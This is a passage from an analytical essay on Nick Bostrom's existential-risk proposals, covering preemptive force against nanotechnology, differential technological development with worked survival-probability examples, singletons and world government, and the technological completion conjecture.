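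The other problem is that a strong country could abuse the proposal. The country best placed to attack might well be the one whose laboratory had built the first assembler, and it would have military and commercial reasons to keep the technology from everyone else. Bostrom wrote of a powerful nation or coalition acting "for its own and the common interest" but did not name anyone who could judge whether the two coincided. The leading country might also have developed its assembler without sufficient regulation, and so have committed the same act of aggression. A better version of the proposal would require the leader to open its own laboratories to inspection before it threatened anyone. Bostrom may have assumed this, but he did not make it a condition. He did recommend a gradual move from unilateral strength to an integrated international security system, but left open which policies would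 achieve it.

### Criticism of the passage

In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk and became a severe critic of Bostrom, objected to the passage. Torres wrote that Bostrom had argued for keeping "preemptive violence" available to realize humanity's potential, and worried about what political leaders might do if they accepted such reasoning. The article also cites a similar worry from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who gave the example of a government that has reason to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons to reduce the risk of extinction. Häggström's example targets Bostrom's later claim that even tiny reductions in existential risk can outweigh enormous numbers of lives. The 2002 passage on force is more restrictive because it requires a high probability of catastrophe.

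Torres's *A Harmful Idea* makes a stronger charge, that Bostrom endorses preemptive war to ensure that humanity creates a posthuman civilization. This misdescribes the assembler scenario, where the purpose of force is to prevent the destruction of humankind. But Torres has a point about the wider paper. Bostrom's remark about sovereignty covers any major existential risk, and his definition of such risks includes a movement that permanently stopped technological progress. Someone who took both literally could justify force against people who only wanted to live without new technology. Bostrom did not draw that conclusion, and his argument about replicators does not require it.

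Balwit replied to the general worry by arguing that an autocrat could use longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, as a cover for his own aims, but could do the same with many ideologies. She added that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm and have written a good deal about the dangers of extreme reasoning. Belfield, answering an earlier short book by Torres, pointed out that critics have long made this kind of objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences, and that longtermists give high priority to peace and disarmament. He conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom himself are right.

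Their replies defend longtermists more convincingly than they defend the passage on force. Heads of government would order any attack, and their character has nothing to do with how longtermists behave. Bostrom also gave these leaders a reason to treat a country's research as aggression before it had attacked anyone, which is more specific than a general concern for the future.

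## What is differential technological development, and how much can it do?

Bostrom doubted that bans would hold, so he recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He noted that how much "we" can change the pace depends on who "we" are. Under this policy, people forgo a dangerous technology only temporarily.

### The two wordings

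Bostrom's definition changed between 2002 and 2019.

| | 2002 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | The "implementation" of dangerous technologies | The "development" of dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk |
| **Speed up** | The "implementation" of beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce hazards from other technologies | The "development" of beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies |

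Read literally, the 2002 definition would let a laboratory finish designing a destructive nanobot as long as nobody built one, while the later definition would slow the research too. Bostrom probably did not intend this difference, because in the same 2002 passage he also wanted to delay the development of biological weapons. The later definition does go further by covering natural dangers such as asteroids. In 2019 he extended the principle to technologies that could devastate civilization without permanently ruining its prospects.

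*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites the 2002 paper for the later wording, but the 2002 paper does not contain it. The wording seems to come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Betz (2017) outlines the book in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and gives the same words with a page reference. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) wrote only that it makes sense to try to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons, and that the best technology policy is hard to work out.

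### Why timing matters if everything arrives anyway

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took up the objection that slowing a technology is pointless if somebody will develop it sooner or later. In his example, a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a field because of its long-term risks, and the scientists reply that someone, somewhere, will do the work regardless. *Differential technological development*, an introduction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length.

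Bostrom answered that even if a technology will be developed anyway, a policymaker can still influence when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noted that scientists rarely argue against increases in their own funding on the grounds that foreign researchers would do the same work anyway, although by that reasoning taxpayers could save their money.

Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it counters. If that is impossible, a shorter gap between the two leaves less time for something to go wrong. If civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, people also have a reason to delay the riskiest ones, even when no particular defence is on the way.

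In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg uses alternative histories to show why the order of inventions matters. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, he thinks, they would have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He also imagines people developing space rockets before nuclear weapons, so that there might already be settlements away from Earth when nuclear war becomes possible. The vaccine example is better because it requires only a different order, with no new technology. But it assumes that Europeans would have shared their vaccines, which people at war with the native population might not have done.

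### What a shorter gap is worth

In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom says that a one-month delay could matter if a dangerous technology poses a significant risk every month until people deploy effective defences.

Suppose a dangerous technology exists for *T* years before there is a defence, and the risk of catastrophe during this gap is a constant *h* per year. The chance of surviving a very short period *dt* is 1 − *h dt*, and multiplying these chances over the whole gap gives exp(−*hT*). If *h* is 0.02, or about 2 per cent a year, the survival probabilities are as follows.

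| Length of the gap | Chance of surviving it |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% |
| 20 years | 67% |
| 50 years | 37% |
| 100 years | 14% |
| Never closes | Falls towards zero |

Shortening the gap from 20 years to 10 therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. Cutting one month from the ten-year gap lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 700. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, that month would save around 11 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation.

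People can shorten the gap by delaying the danger or by hastening the defence, and ten years of either has the same effect on *T*. Delaying both by ten years leaves the gap unchanged. This is the main difference between Bostrom's principle and a general slowdown, and the wiki article *Differential progress* describes the principle as his alternative to slowing all technology. For the same reason, bringing every invention forward by the same number of years does not help. The introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes a similar point from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, the same things would have happened a century sooner.

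The assumption of a constant risk is probably too simple. Bostrom thought in 2002 that once many people share a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it from spreading further, so the yearly risk might start near zero and rise. Suppose it rises steadily and averages 2 per cent over a 20-year gap. The chance of surviving the whole gap is still 67 per cent, but a 10-year gap leaves out the most dangerous years, so the chance of surviving it is now 90 per cent, which makes delay worth even more.

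If no defence ever comes, delay is worth much less. In the constant-risk case, postponing the dangerous technology by ten years gives people ten more safe years, after which they face the same odds. Halving the yearly risk would double the average time until disaster from 50 years to 100, but the disaster would still come. Bostrom accepted this limit in 2019, writing that differential technological development is not by itself a solution where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. He thought protective technology against nuclear weapons, for example, might be impossible. For such cases he looked to stronger policing and global governance.

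### Superintelligence first

Most of Bostrom's 2002 examples were straightforward, such as developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities. His most surprising recommendation was to develop superintelligence early.

Bostrom thought superintelligence was dangerous, but he argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, so developing it first would not add to them. Once it existed, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important for superintelligence to arise from copying human minds into computers rather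 than from artificial intelligence, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

This argument has two weak points. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence could help attackers more than defenders, and so make the danger from nanotechnology worse. Bostrom's argument also assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can use extra time to learn how to control it, developing nanotechnology first may be safer.

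Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster on its own and a 2 per cent risk if a superintelligence is already helping with the defence. If superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk whenever it is developed, developing it first gives a 69 per cent chance of surviving both, against 63 per cent for developing it second. But if further preparation would reduce its risk to 20 per cent, developing it second gives 72 per cent. The best order therefore depends on how much the extra preparation would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

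Starting early is also different from finishing early. Betz's outline of *Superintelligence* includes an argument that an early start would give people more time to prepare, because society will prepare seriously only after a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts from a lower level of technology will take longer to succeed. This is a better argument than the one from 2002, but it fails if the early effort attracts so much money and talent that it finishes sooner than expected.

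Bostrom also recommended pursuing intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance "as vigorously as possible". Greater intelligence would help people deal with many dangers, and surveillance would help governments enforce regulations. Governments that followed his advice on surveillance might eventually be able to enforce some of the bans he had ruled out. Nielsen, however, expects surveillance to increase risk by default, because governments can use it for tyranny.

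### Which technologies are protective?

A government that adopted the principle would have to decide which technologies to slow and which to speed up. In 2019 Bostrom gave some cases he considered fairly obvious. He advised researchers not to work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which might let a state make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy, and he doubted that slightly cheaper nuclear power could outweigh that risk. He also advised against work on biological weapons and on any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. He favoured technologies for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

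Nielsen argues that the classification is often much harder than this, and that well-informed people confidently disagree about it. A shield against nuclear missiles seems defensive, but a country behind one might be more willing to strike first because it would have less fear of retaliation. Some people regard geoengineering as a defence against climate change, although Bostrom used it as an example of a dangerous technology. An army could even use vaccines offensively by vaccinating its own side and then releasing the disease.

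Betz's outline has a similar difficulty. He lists the same principle as a reason to slow cognitive enhancement, because smarter people might build superintelligence sooner, and as a reason not to, because they might also learn how to control it.

Research can also produce a danger that nobody was looking for, as the mousepox experiment did. A policy that slowed only weapons research would not have affected that experiment.

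The principle is still useful despite these examples. Nielsen considers aircraft safety and fire-resistant building materials clear cases, and he thinks vaccines are protective on balance. The principle works best for narrow technologies, such as laser enrichment or a test for a particular disease, because the difficulty mostly concerns broad ones with many uses. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess whether a line of work still reduces risk. This is sensible, although a field may be hard to cut back after years of funding.

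### Can people see far enough ahead?

The principle also requires foresight. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits have grown up around it, and change is expensive. As Sandberg puts it, the people affected are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most.

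Some writers conclude that society should usually leave technological progress alone. *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* calls the ability to predict and plan for such factors "highly limited". It presumes that economic and technological development is good, but allows that strong enough considerations could overturn that presumption.

Bostrom's own 2002 advice supports the doubts about foresight. He counted work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and Nielsen suspects that few people would today. In 2002 more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology than about machine intelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. Nielsen wonders how far such judgements simply follow whatever danger people are talking about. He does not conclude that Bostrom was wrong, and has come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence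 to develop their defences.

Bostrom cited Collingridge in 2019 and agreed that the principle of differential technological development was hard to apply, but thought people who care about the long term should still try. Some technical requirements can be predicted early. Sandberg mentions that the Swedish thinker Emanuel Swedenborg realized in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would need an engine with enough power for its weight. People can sometimes work out in the same way which step a weapon depends on, long before anyone can take that step.

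People could also wait until a danger is close, when they would know much more about it. Nielsen considers this "just-in-time" approach tempting. It works well when a defence takes months to develop. If it takes 20 years and people start only when the danger arrives, they will go without it for 20 years. Early work on defences is therefore a kind of insurance, and some of the money will go on dangers that never appear.

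### Rivals and linked technologies

Competitors who carry on can undo a delay, just as they can undo a ban. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why even fairly altruistic researchers might develop a technology that gives its inventors a small benefit but does a larger harm to everybody. They expect the harm to happen regardless, and would rather have the benefit themselves than leave it to others.

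Bostrom replied in 2019 that each researcher makes at least some difference to when a discovery is made. If their work made no difference, he argued, it would be a waste of time and they should stop for that reason. This is a good answer to an individual scientist but a weaker one to a government, which may fear that a rival's lead is a danger in itself.

In 2002 Bostrom regarded a development that helped attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless it was made by a country "we identify as responsible". He counted such a development as an advantage, because the country would gain superiority over its potential enemies. But rival governments could each claim to be the responsible one, and each would then have a reason to speed up development. The principle would lead to an arms race, which Bostrom himself feared.

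Restraint by one government can still cause some delay. In 1996 the United States barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg notes that privately funded work on embryonic stem cells continued and that some American states added their own money. A government can also slow a rival without its agreement. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits on computer chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks it might take well over a decade to replicate ASML's advantage. But this kind of pressure works only where there is a bottleneck, which nanotechnology seemed to lack.

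Speeding up a defence requires much less cooperation, since one country or foundation can pay for a vaccine that everybody uses. Sandberg therefore thinks that speeding up helpful technologies deserves more attention. The problem is finding somebody to pay. Nielsen points out that markets are good at supplying safety when a danger strikes customers quickly and visibly. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is distant or falls on other people. Few customers will pay for protection against an engineered disease that nobody has released, so governments or charities would have to.

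Some technologies are also hard to separate from one another. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and imagined that elastic bands might join some of the balls, so that pulling one out brings others with it. Faster DNA synthesis, for instance, helps people who make vaccines as well as people who might make a pathogen, so a government that slows it to stop the pathogen also slows work on vaccines.

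One solution is to control who can use the shared technology without slowing its development. Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. Vaccine makers could then continue their work, although they would depend on those companies. This would slow research less than delaying the technology would, but it requires countries to cooperate, because a malicious customer could look for a supplier in the country with the weakest rules.

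Nielsen raises a different objection, that the principle assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which shifts power within society towards the people who understand and control it. This is true of accelerating some technologies but less true of delaying others, since a government can delay a biological weapon without inventing anything.

### Later versions

For years, people discussed the idea mainly within the circle interested in existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to bring it into mainstream discussion of technology policy. Their model was climate change, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones to prevent a harm. Besides delaying or halting technologies that raise risk, they recommend favouring three kinds that reduce it:

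- **Safety technologies** make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for power stations that burn fossil fuels.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people from another technology's effects, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- **Substitute technologies** do the same job with less risk, as low-emission energy sources can.

Sandbrink and colleagues define the approach as affecting the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. This partly answers Nielsen's worry about classification, because it is easier to judge whether a technology reduces one particular risk than whether it is beneficial overall. A missile shield might still be hard to judge. The approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They present it as one way of generating options, which governments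 should then examine more broadly. The climate example is an easier case than most of Bostrom's, because people already knew what harm they wanted to prevent.

In his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive accelerationism", which means accelerating the technologies that favour defence. The name adapts that of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Because Buterin's approach relies mostly on building things, it largely avoids the problem of getting rivals to hold back, but it also offers little against a weapon for which there is no defence.

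The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, draws on defensive accelerationism and differential technology development in a recent essay on AI policy. *Preparing for launch* argues that dangerous AI capabilities will spread rapidly, yet too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers. It treats finding the right order in which to develop technologies as a task for public investment.

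*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a reason for urgency by arguing that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably make technology develop very rapidly. A defence that needed 20 years of research might then need only two, but people must also manufacture and distribute it, and faster research may not speed that up much. If a 20-year gap consists of ten years of research and ten of production and distribution, making research ten times faster shortens it only to 11 years. Several dangerous technologies might also arrive at about the same time, and their yearly risks would add up. With five of them at 2 per cent each, the chance of surviving an 11-year gap would be about 33 per cent, which is lower than the chance of surviving a 20-year gap with one.

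## Could a single world authority control dangerous technology?

Rivalry can defeat both bans and delays. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a more distant danger that comes from rivalry itself, and suggested that only a single world authority, which he called a singleton, might be able to prevent it.

### The evolutionary whimper

The danger is that competition will gradually eliminate the things people value. Bostrom argued for this in eleven steps, which he offered as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings, but this is weak evidence that it usually leads to anything so valuable, because there would be no observers on planets where it did not. Humans are still evolving, but slowly, since a human generation takes at least 15 years or so. Minds that run on computers might evolve very fast, because they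 could copy themselves almost instantly, predict some of the pressures on them, and redesign themselves in advance.

Some of these minds, which Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no economic return. Minds without hobbies would invest everything and grow faster than the hobbyists. Humans and other primates play, presumably because play was useful to their ancestors, but the activities that are useful in the future may not be ones that people today would value, and may not even involve consciousness.

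The faster a population without hobbies multiplies, the sooner it pulls ahead of hobbyists. Suppose hobbyists spend a tenth of their resources on hobbies and so grow a tenth more slowly. If the population without hobbies doubles every 14 years, the ratio of hobbyists to the others halves about every 140 years. If it doubles every month, the ratio halves every ten months and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value in a little more than eight years.

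The hobbyists in this example are still growing in absolute terms. Bostrom thought they would be safe from extinction only if somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, which seems hard to do over cosmic distances. Otherwise more efficient competitors would take their resources and they would die out. Even with perfect enforcement, their share might shrink so much that the outcome would count as a whimper, his term for the gradual loss of what people value.

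Bostrom's remedy was to change what evolution rewards, for instance by taxing minds that have no hobbies. In his example, a tax of a tenth of what they would have reinvested would cancel their advantage. But a neighbouring society without the tax would outgrow the one that had it. He concluded that the remedy might work only if there were a single independent agent at the highest level of organization.

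The argument has several weaknesses. Bostrom made his conclusion conditional on the activities people value being unproductive, but he did not show that they will be. Hobbyists also need not die out without a world authority to enforce their property rights. If defending a territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, they could keep what they have, although their share would still shrink. *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about this kind of competition, lists such a defensive advantage among the possible ways to prevent it, alongside world government and strong global coordination.

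It is also unclear why coordination requires a single agent. Several independent societies could agree by treaty to impose the same tax. But each would gain by cheating, and a small cheating population that doubled every month would soon be large, so the treaty would need very quick enforcement. Competition might even produce coordination by itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolution among copied minds would favour groups of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also make it more likely that human values are overridden, so they would offer the hobbyists little protection.

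Bostrom expected a whimper to take a relatively long time, but he thought it mattered for policy much sooner because it might be impossible to stop once it had begun. If he was right, a world authority would have to exist before the digital minds multiplied.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

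His examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. He also thought one might form without any central government. All advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values, or a moral code might spread everywhere because its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Such a code would count only if it coordinated behaviour across world society.

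Singletons are easy to confuse with some more familiar arrangements.

| | Why it need not be a singleton | When it would be one |
|---|---|---|
| **World government** | Independent space colonies might defy it | Nobody within reach can threaten its supremacy |
| **Hegemon, the strongest state among many** | Other states keep their own armies and may catch up | It can permanently stop them from catching up |
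| **Totalitarian state, which tries to control nearly all of its people's lives** | Other states exist beyond its borders | It rules everyone and can defeat any challenge |

The United States was a hegemon after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but it did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Nazi Germany was totalitarian but had powerful enemies. A singleton, though, could leave people as free as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagined a machine that guaranteed security and carried out a few other minimal functions of government, and that people hardly noticed in daily life.

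A singleton must, by definition, be able to stop threats to its own existence, including anyone who could use a technology to destroy civilization. A democratic world republic with today's police would therefore stop being a singleton as soon as somebody invented such a technology. It remains uncertain whether any real government could acquire the necessary power, and what else it would do with that power.

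### Arms races, space and proliferation

Bostrom thought the various kinds of singleton could all solve global coordination problems. These are situations in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to.

An arms race is the simplest case. If a rival builds a new weapon, a state needs the weapon to protect itself, and if the rival doesn't, the state can gain an advantage by building it first. Both states therefore build it, and both end up in greater danger. Bostrom pointed out that arms races are costly even when no war follows. Under a singleton, no state could threaten another, so none would need the weapon for protection. Any region that built it anyway would be breaking a law that the singleton could enforce.

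A race to colonize space has a similar structure. Bostrom cited a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, competing colonists would use up the resources they reached. Those who used everything they had to send out more probes would spread further than those who stopped to build something worthwhile. A singleton could divide up the territory, but it would have to act before the first probes left, because it might never catch them.

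The spread of a dangerous technology is the problem closest to the one Bostrom considered in 2002. In his assembler scenario, a coalition had to persuade or threaten every country that refused controls. A singleton could inspect laboratories anywhere under its own law, without needing a country's agreement or going to war with it. This would remove the problem of countries that hold out, but not that of malicious individuals who work in secret. The singleton would need extensive monitoring to find them, as the coalition did.

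If a singleton could do all this, people could forgo a technology for as long as they liked. They could also keep a temporary ban in force until a defence was ready, however long that took. Keeping the ban in force for long enough was the weak point of Bostrom's plan for assemblers.

### Why Bostrom expected one to form

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought the hypothesis was more likely true than not.

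Bostrom's historical reason was that people have organized themselves on larger and larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. If this trend continued, it would lead to a single organization for the world. But the trend is uneven. Since 1945 many new sovereign states have appeared as empires broke up, and the United Nations, which grew from 51 members to 193, has neither of the powers in his definition.

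Bostrom also thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography might make a centralized one harder. The more direct route is a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology that gives one group a decisive lead, which it uses to stop everyone else from catching up. Such a takeover is also one of the dangers he wanted a singleton to prevent, since the winners might harm the rest of humanity or take most of its resources. A singleton that already existed could share the breakthrough's benefits more fairly.

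Public support might grow too, especially after a catastrophe. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. But the disasters that concerned him most, unlike a world war, might leave no survivors to learn from them.

Finally, Bostrom thought that a singleton might last for ever, because its technology would let it suppress any challenge. This strengthens the hypothesis considerably. If a permanent singleton has only a 5 per cent chance of forming in each century, the chance that one forms within 2,000 years is about 64 per cent. But extinction is also permanent, and if it too had a 5 per cent chance in each century, the eventual chance of a singleton would be only about one half.

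### When the authority is the disaster

A singleton could cause two of the disasters on Bostrom's 2002 list, the crunch under a misguided world government and the shriek under a repressive global regime. These disasters are existential because they would be permanent, and the same permanence would make a singleton useful for enforcing a ban. *Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of world government, predicts that a single government would reduce most large existential risks and make workable rules for synthetic biology and AI at least conceivable. But it also counts a stable world tyranny as an existential risk itself.

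Bostrom acknowledged the danger of a bad singleton in his 2005 note. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, other states may invade, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. He suggested that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. He also warned that creating a singleton by force while its opponents were still powerful could be harmful and risky.

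The fullest argument against world government appeared in a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined the twentieth-century regimes that together killed over 100 million civilians. He argued that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

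Caplan found it encouraging that the main totalitarian regimes had been brief. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he recalled that Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that China let its people live more normally after Mao. But he wondered whether this was an accident. Totalitarian rulers need successors who share their beliefs. They also need to keep up with freer countries, which means exposing those successors to outside influences that may weaken their faith. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with, so it could isolate its future leaders. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem.

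Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In a later Econlib post (2008), he quoted his chapter's warning that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the excuse for a world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. But he also told readers that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

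Whether Caplan is right depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster without a world authority, the minimum Bostrom gave in 2002, and that an authority would cut this to 10 per cent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, as it is under Bostrom's maxipok rule, creating the authority improves the odds as long as its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 17 per cent. But if the original danger is only 5 per cent and the authority would cut it to 2 per cent, that limit falls to about 3 per cent. Caplan said that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, so his opposition is consistent with his estimates.

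His general case for caution is weaker. He argued that moderation and inaction are underrated, since countries that did nothing about poverty often became rich, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. But poverty can shrink without a government campaign because people have a reason to make themselves richer. There is no similar reason to expect a self-replicating weapon to become less dangerous if governments leave it alone.

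One reader of the Econlib extracts objected that a would-be dictator usually needs a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have none. But dictators can find enemies at home, as Stalin did, and a government whose purpose is to stop anybody from building a doomsday weapon would have a permanent excuse to look for them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a case against world government that applies even if the government is not tyrannical. People harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and voters, who often know little about national politics, would have even more to learn. Another argument is that the world's problems can be solved without a world government. This is reasonable for problems like the ozone layer, but much harder to accept for a technology that could kill everyone after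 a single breach.

Vojin Rakić and Ćirković (2016) wanted to avoid extinction but rejected illiberal or totalitarian ways of doing so. They proposed voluntary moral enhancement, meaning biomedical treatments that people could choose in order to become more moral. This would leave people free, and it might reduce the number who would want to misuse a weapon. But those most likely to misuse one might also be the least likely to volunteer.

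A constitution might reduce the danger that Caplan described. By definition, a singleton's world order must be secure, but its rulers need not stay the same. Voters in a world republic could replace their government while the republic remained supreme. But any government that decided to stop holding elections could use the police and monitoring systems that had protected the republic, and no outside power could intervene.

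### The narrower demand of 2019

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued for stronger global governance, which need not be a singleton. He wrote that the present world has "no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems", particularly when vital national security interests are at stake. Countries could create such a mechanism for a few dangerous technologies and keep control of their own taxes, borders and most of their laws. A singleton would have the final say over all of these. Bostrom also treated policing individuals as a requirement separate from global governance, whereas a singleton by definition can stop any internal threat.

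In practice the difference might be small. A body that could reliably stop the United States or China from building a weapon would have to be stronger than either of them, at least in that field, and able to stop them from leaving when they disagreed with it. Bostrom did not rule out going further. He discussed moves towards a "unipolar world order" and thought people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

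Limited governance has one advantage over a singleton in that countries could end it. If they gave an agency authority over a single technology, they could take that authority back once a defence was available, or if the agency abused it. But this also weakens protection against a danger that has no defence, because a later generation might abolish the agency too soon.

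## Will every possible technology be developed sooner or later?

Even a world authority might be unable to prevent a technology forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that if research continues long enough, people will gain every important ability that technology could give them. If he is right, banning one invention while other research continues can only delay it.

### The technological completion conjecture

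Bostrom first wrote that if technology keeps developing on a broad front, people might in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. His bolder technological completion conjecture replaces "most" with "all", on the condition that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He repeated the conjecture in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*.

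Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A capability is something people can do, and several technologies may provide the same one. Aeroplanes and airships both let people fly, so the conjecture would hold for flight even if nobody had built an airship. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, leaves out the words "important" and "basic", which makes the claim stronger than Bostrom's. But he did not define either word, so it is hard to tell which missing capabilities would count against his claim.

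Bostrom thought research priorities affect which capabilities people gain first, but not which they gain in the end. People may reach a neglected capability by a different technological route, or general progress in instruments and knowledge may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compared research to pouring sand into a box. The sand piles up first where you pour it, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

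This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban a weapon but keep the surrounding science. Suppose all governments forbid work on a lethal virus for a century while medicine advances. By then, a student might be able to make the virus in a week with ordinary hospital equipment.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be so difficult that people never manage to build it. Or people might be able to build it but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent ban on one technology, if it worked, would make the conjecture false in this second way. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail, because they would have to know that already to accept the conjecture.

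The conjecture is also in tension with Bostrom's expectation that a singleton will probably form, because a permanent singleton could forbid even tiny efforts to develop a technology. Bostrom could reply that the singleton itself would have the capability and decline to use it, and he did write that people may obtain a capability and never use it. But a government can know how a weapon works without being able to build one quickly, and it is unclear whether that would count as having the capability.

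The condition that research continues could also fail. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against assuming this, especially where existential risks are concerned. If a weapon killed everyone in 2100, for example, nobody would be left to invent later technologies.

### Could people choose to stop?

Bostrom discussed relinquishment in the 2009 chapter while asking why technological development might level off for good before people reached a posthuman condition. One possible reason was that people might decide to stop. He saw four difficulties:

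1. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, although innovation now looks almost unstoppable.
2. The decision would have to apply everywhere, leaving no country or underground movement able to carry on.
3. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
4. Whatever brought all this about must not itself make people's condition posthuman, as worldwide mind control or intensive surveillance might.

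These difficulties apply to a halt to technological development in general, which Bostrom rejected again in 2019. A ban on one weapon faces fewer of them. Hardly anyone wants a nanobot that eats the biosphere, so it is easy to find people unwilling to build one. The ban could also succeed whether or not its enforcers changed the human condition. It is still hard to apply the ban everywhere and make it last, and this gets harder as general research makes the weapon easier to build.

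### Did Bostrom think technology was beyond human control?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and drives changes in society. Bostrom's early writings partly reflect this view, but he was far from saying that people have no influence.

While Bostrom was a lecturer at Yale, his dialogue "The World in 2050", in which three polymaths debate destructive nanotechnology, was online. According to Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*, the dialogue ends with the claim that slowing down would make the risks even bigger, and that the best course is to press on "with all possible speed". A character makes this claim, so it may not have been Bostrom's own opinion. It resembles his 2002 advice to develop superintelligence early, because the character says that people need greater-than-human intelligence to build their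 defences.

His tone was more cautious in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short summary of his views on how to judge new technologies. He suggested asking how well ethicists would have assessed agriculture or the printing press in advance. Gutenberg's press helped bring about mass literacy, and a few hundred years later an improved version printed copies of *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom thought such comparisons might make people humbler about how far individuals or groups can predictably steer technology for the better.

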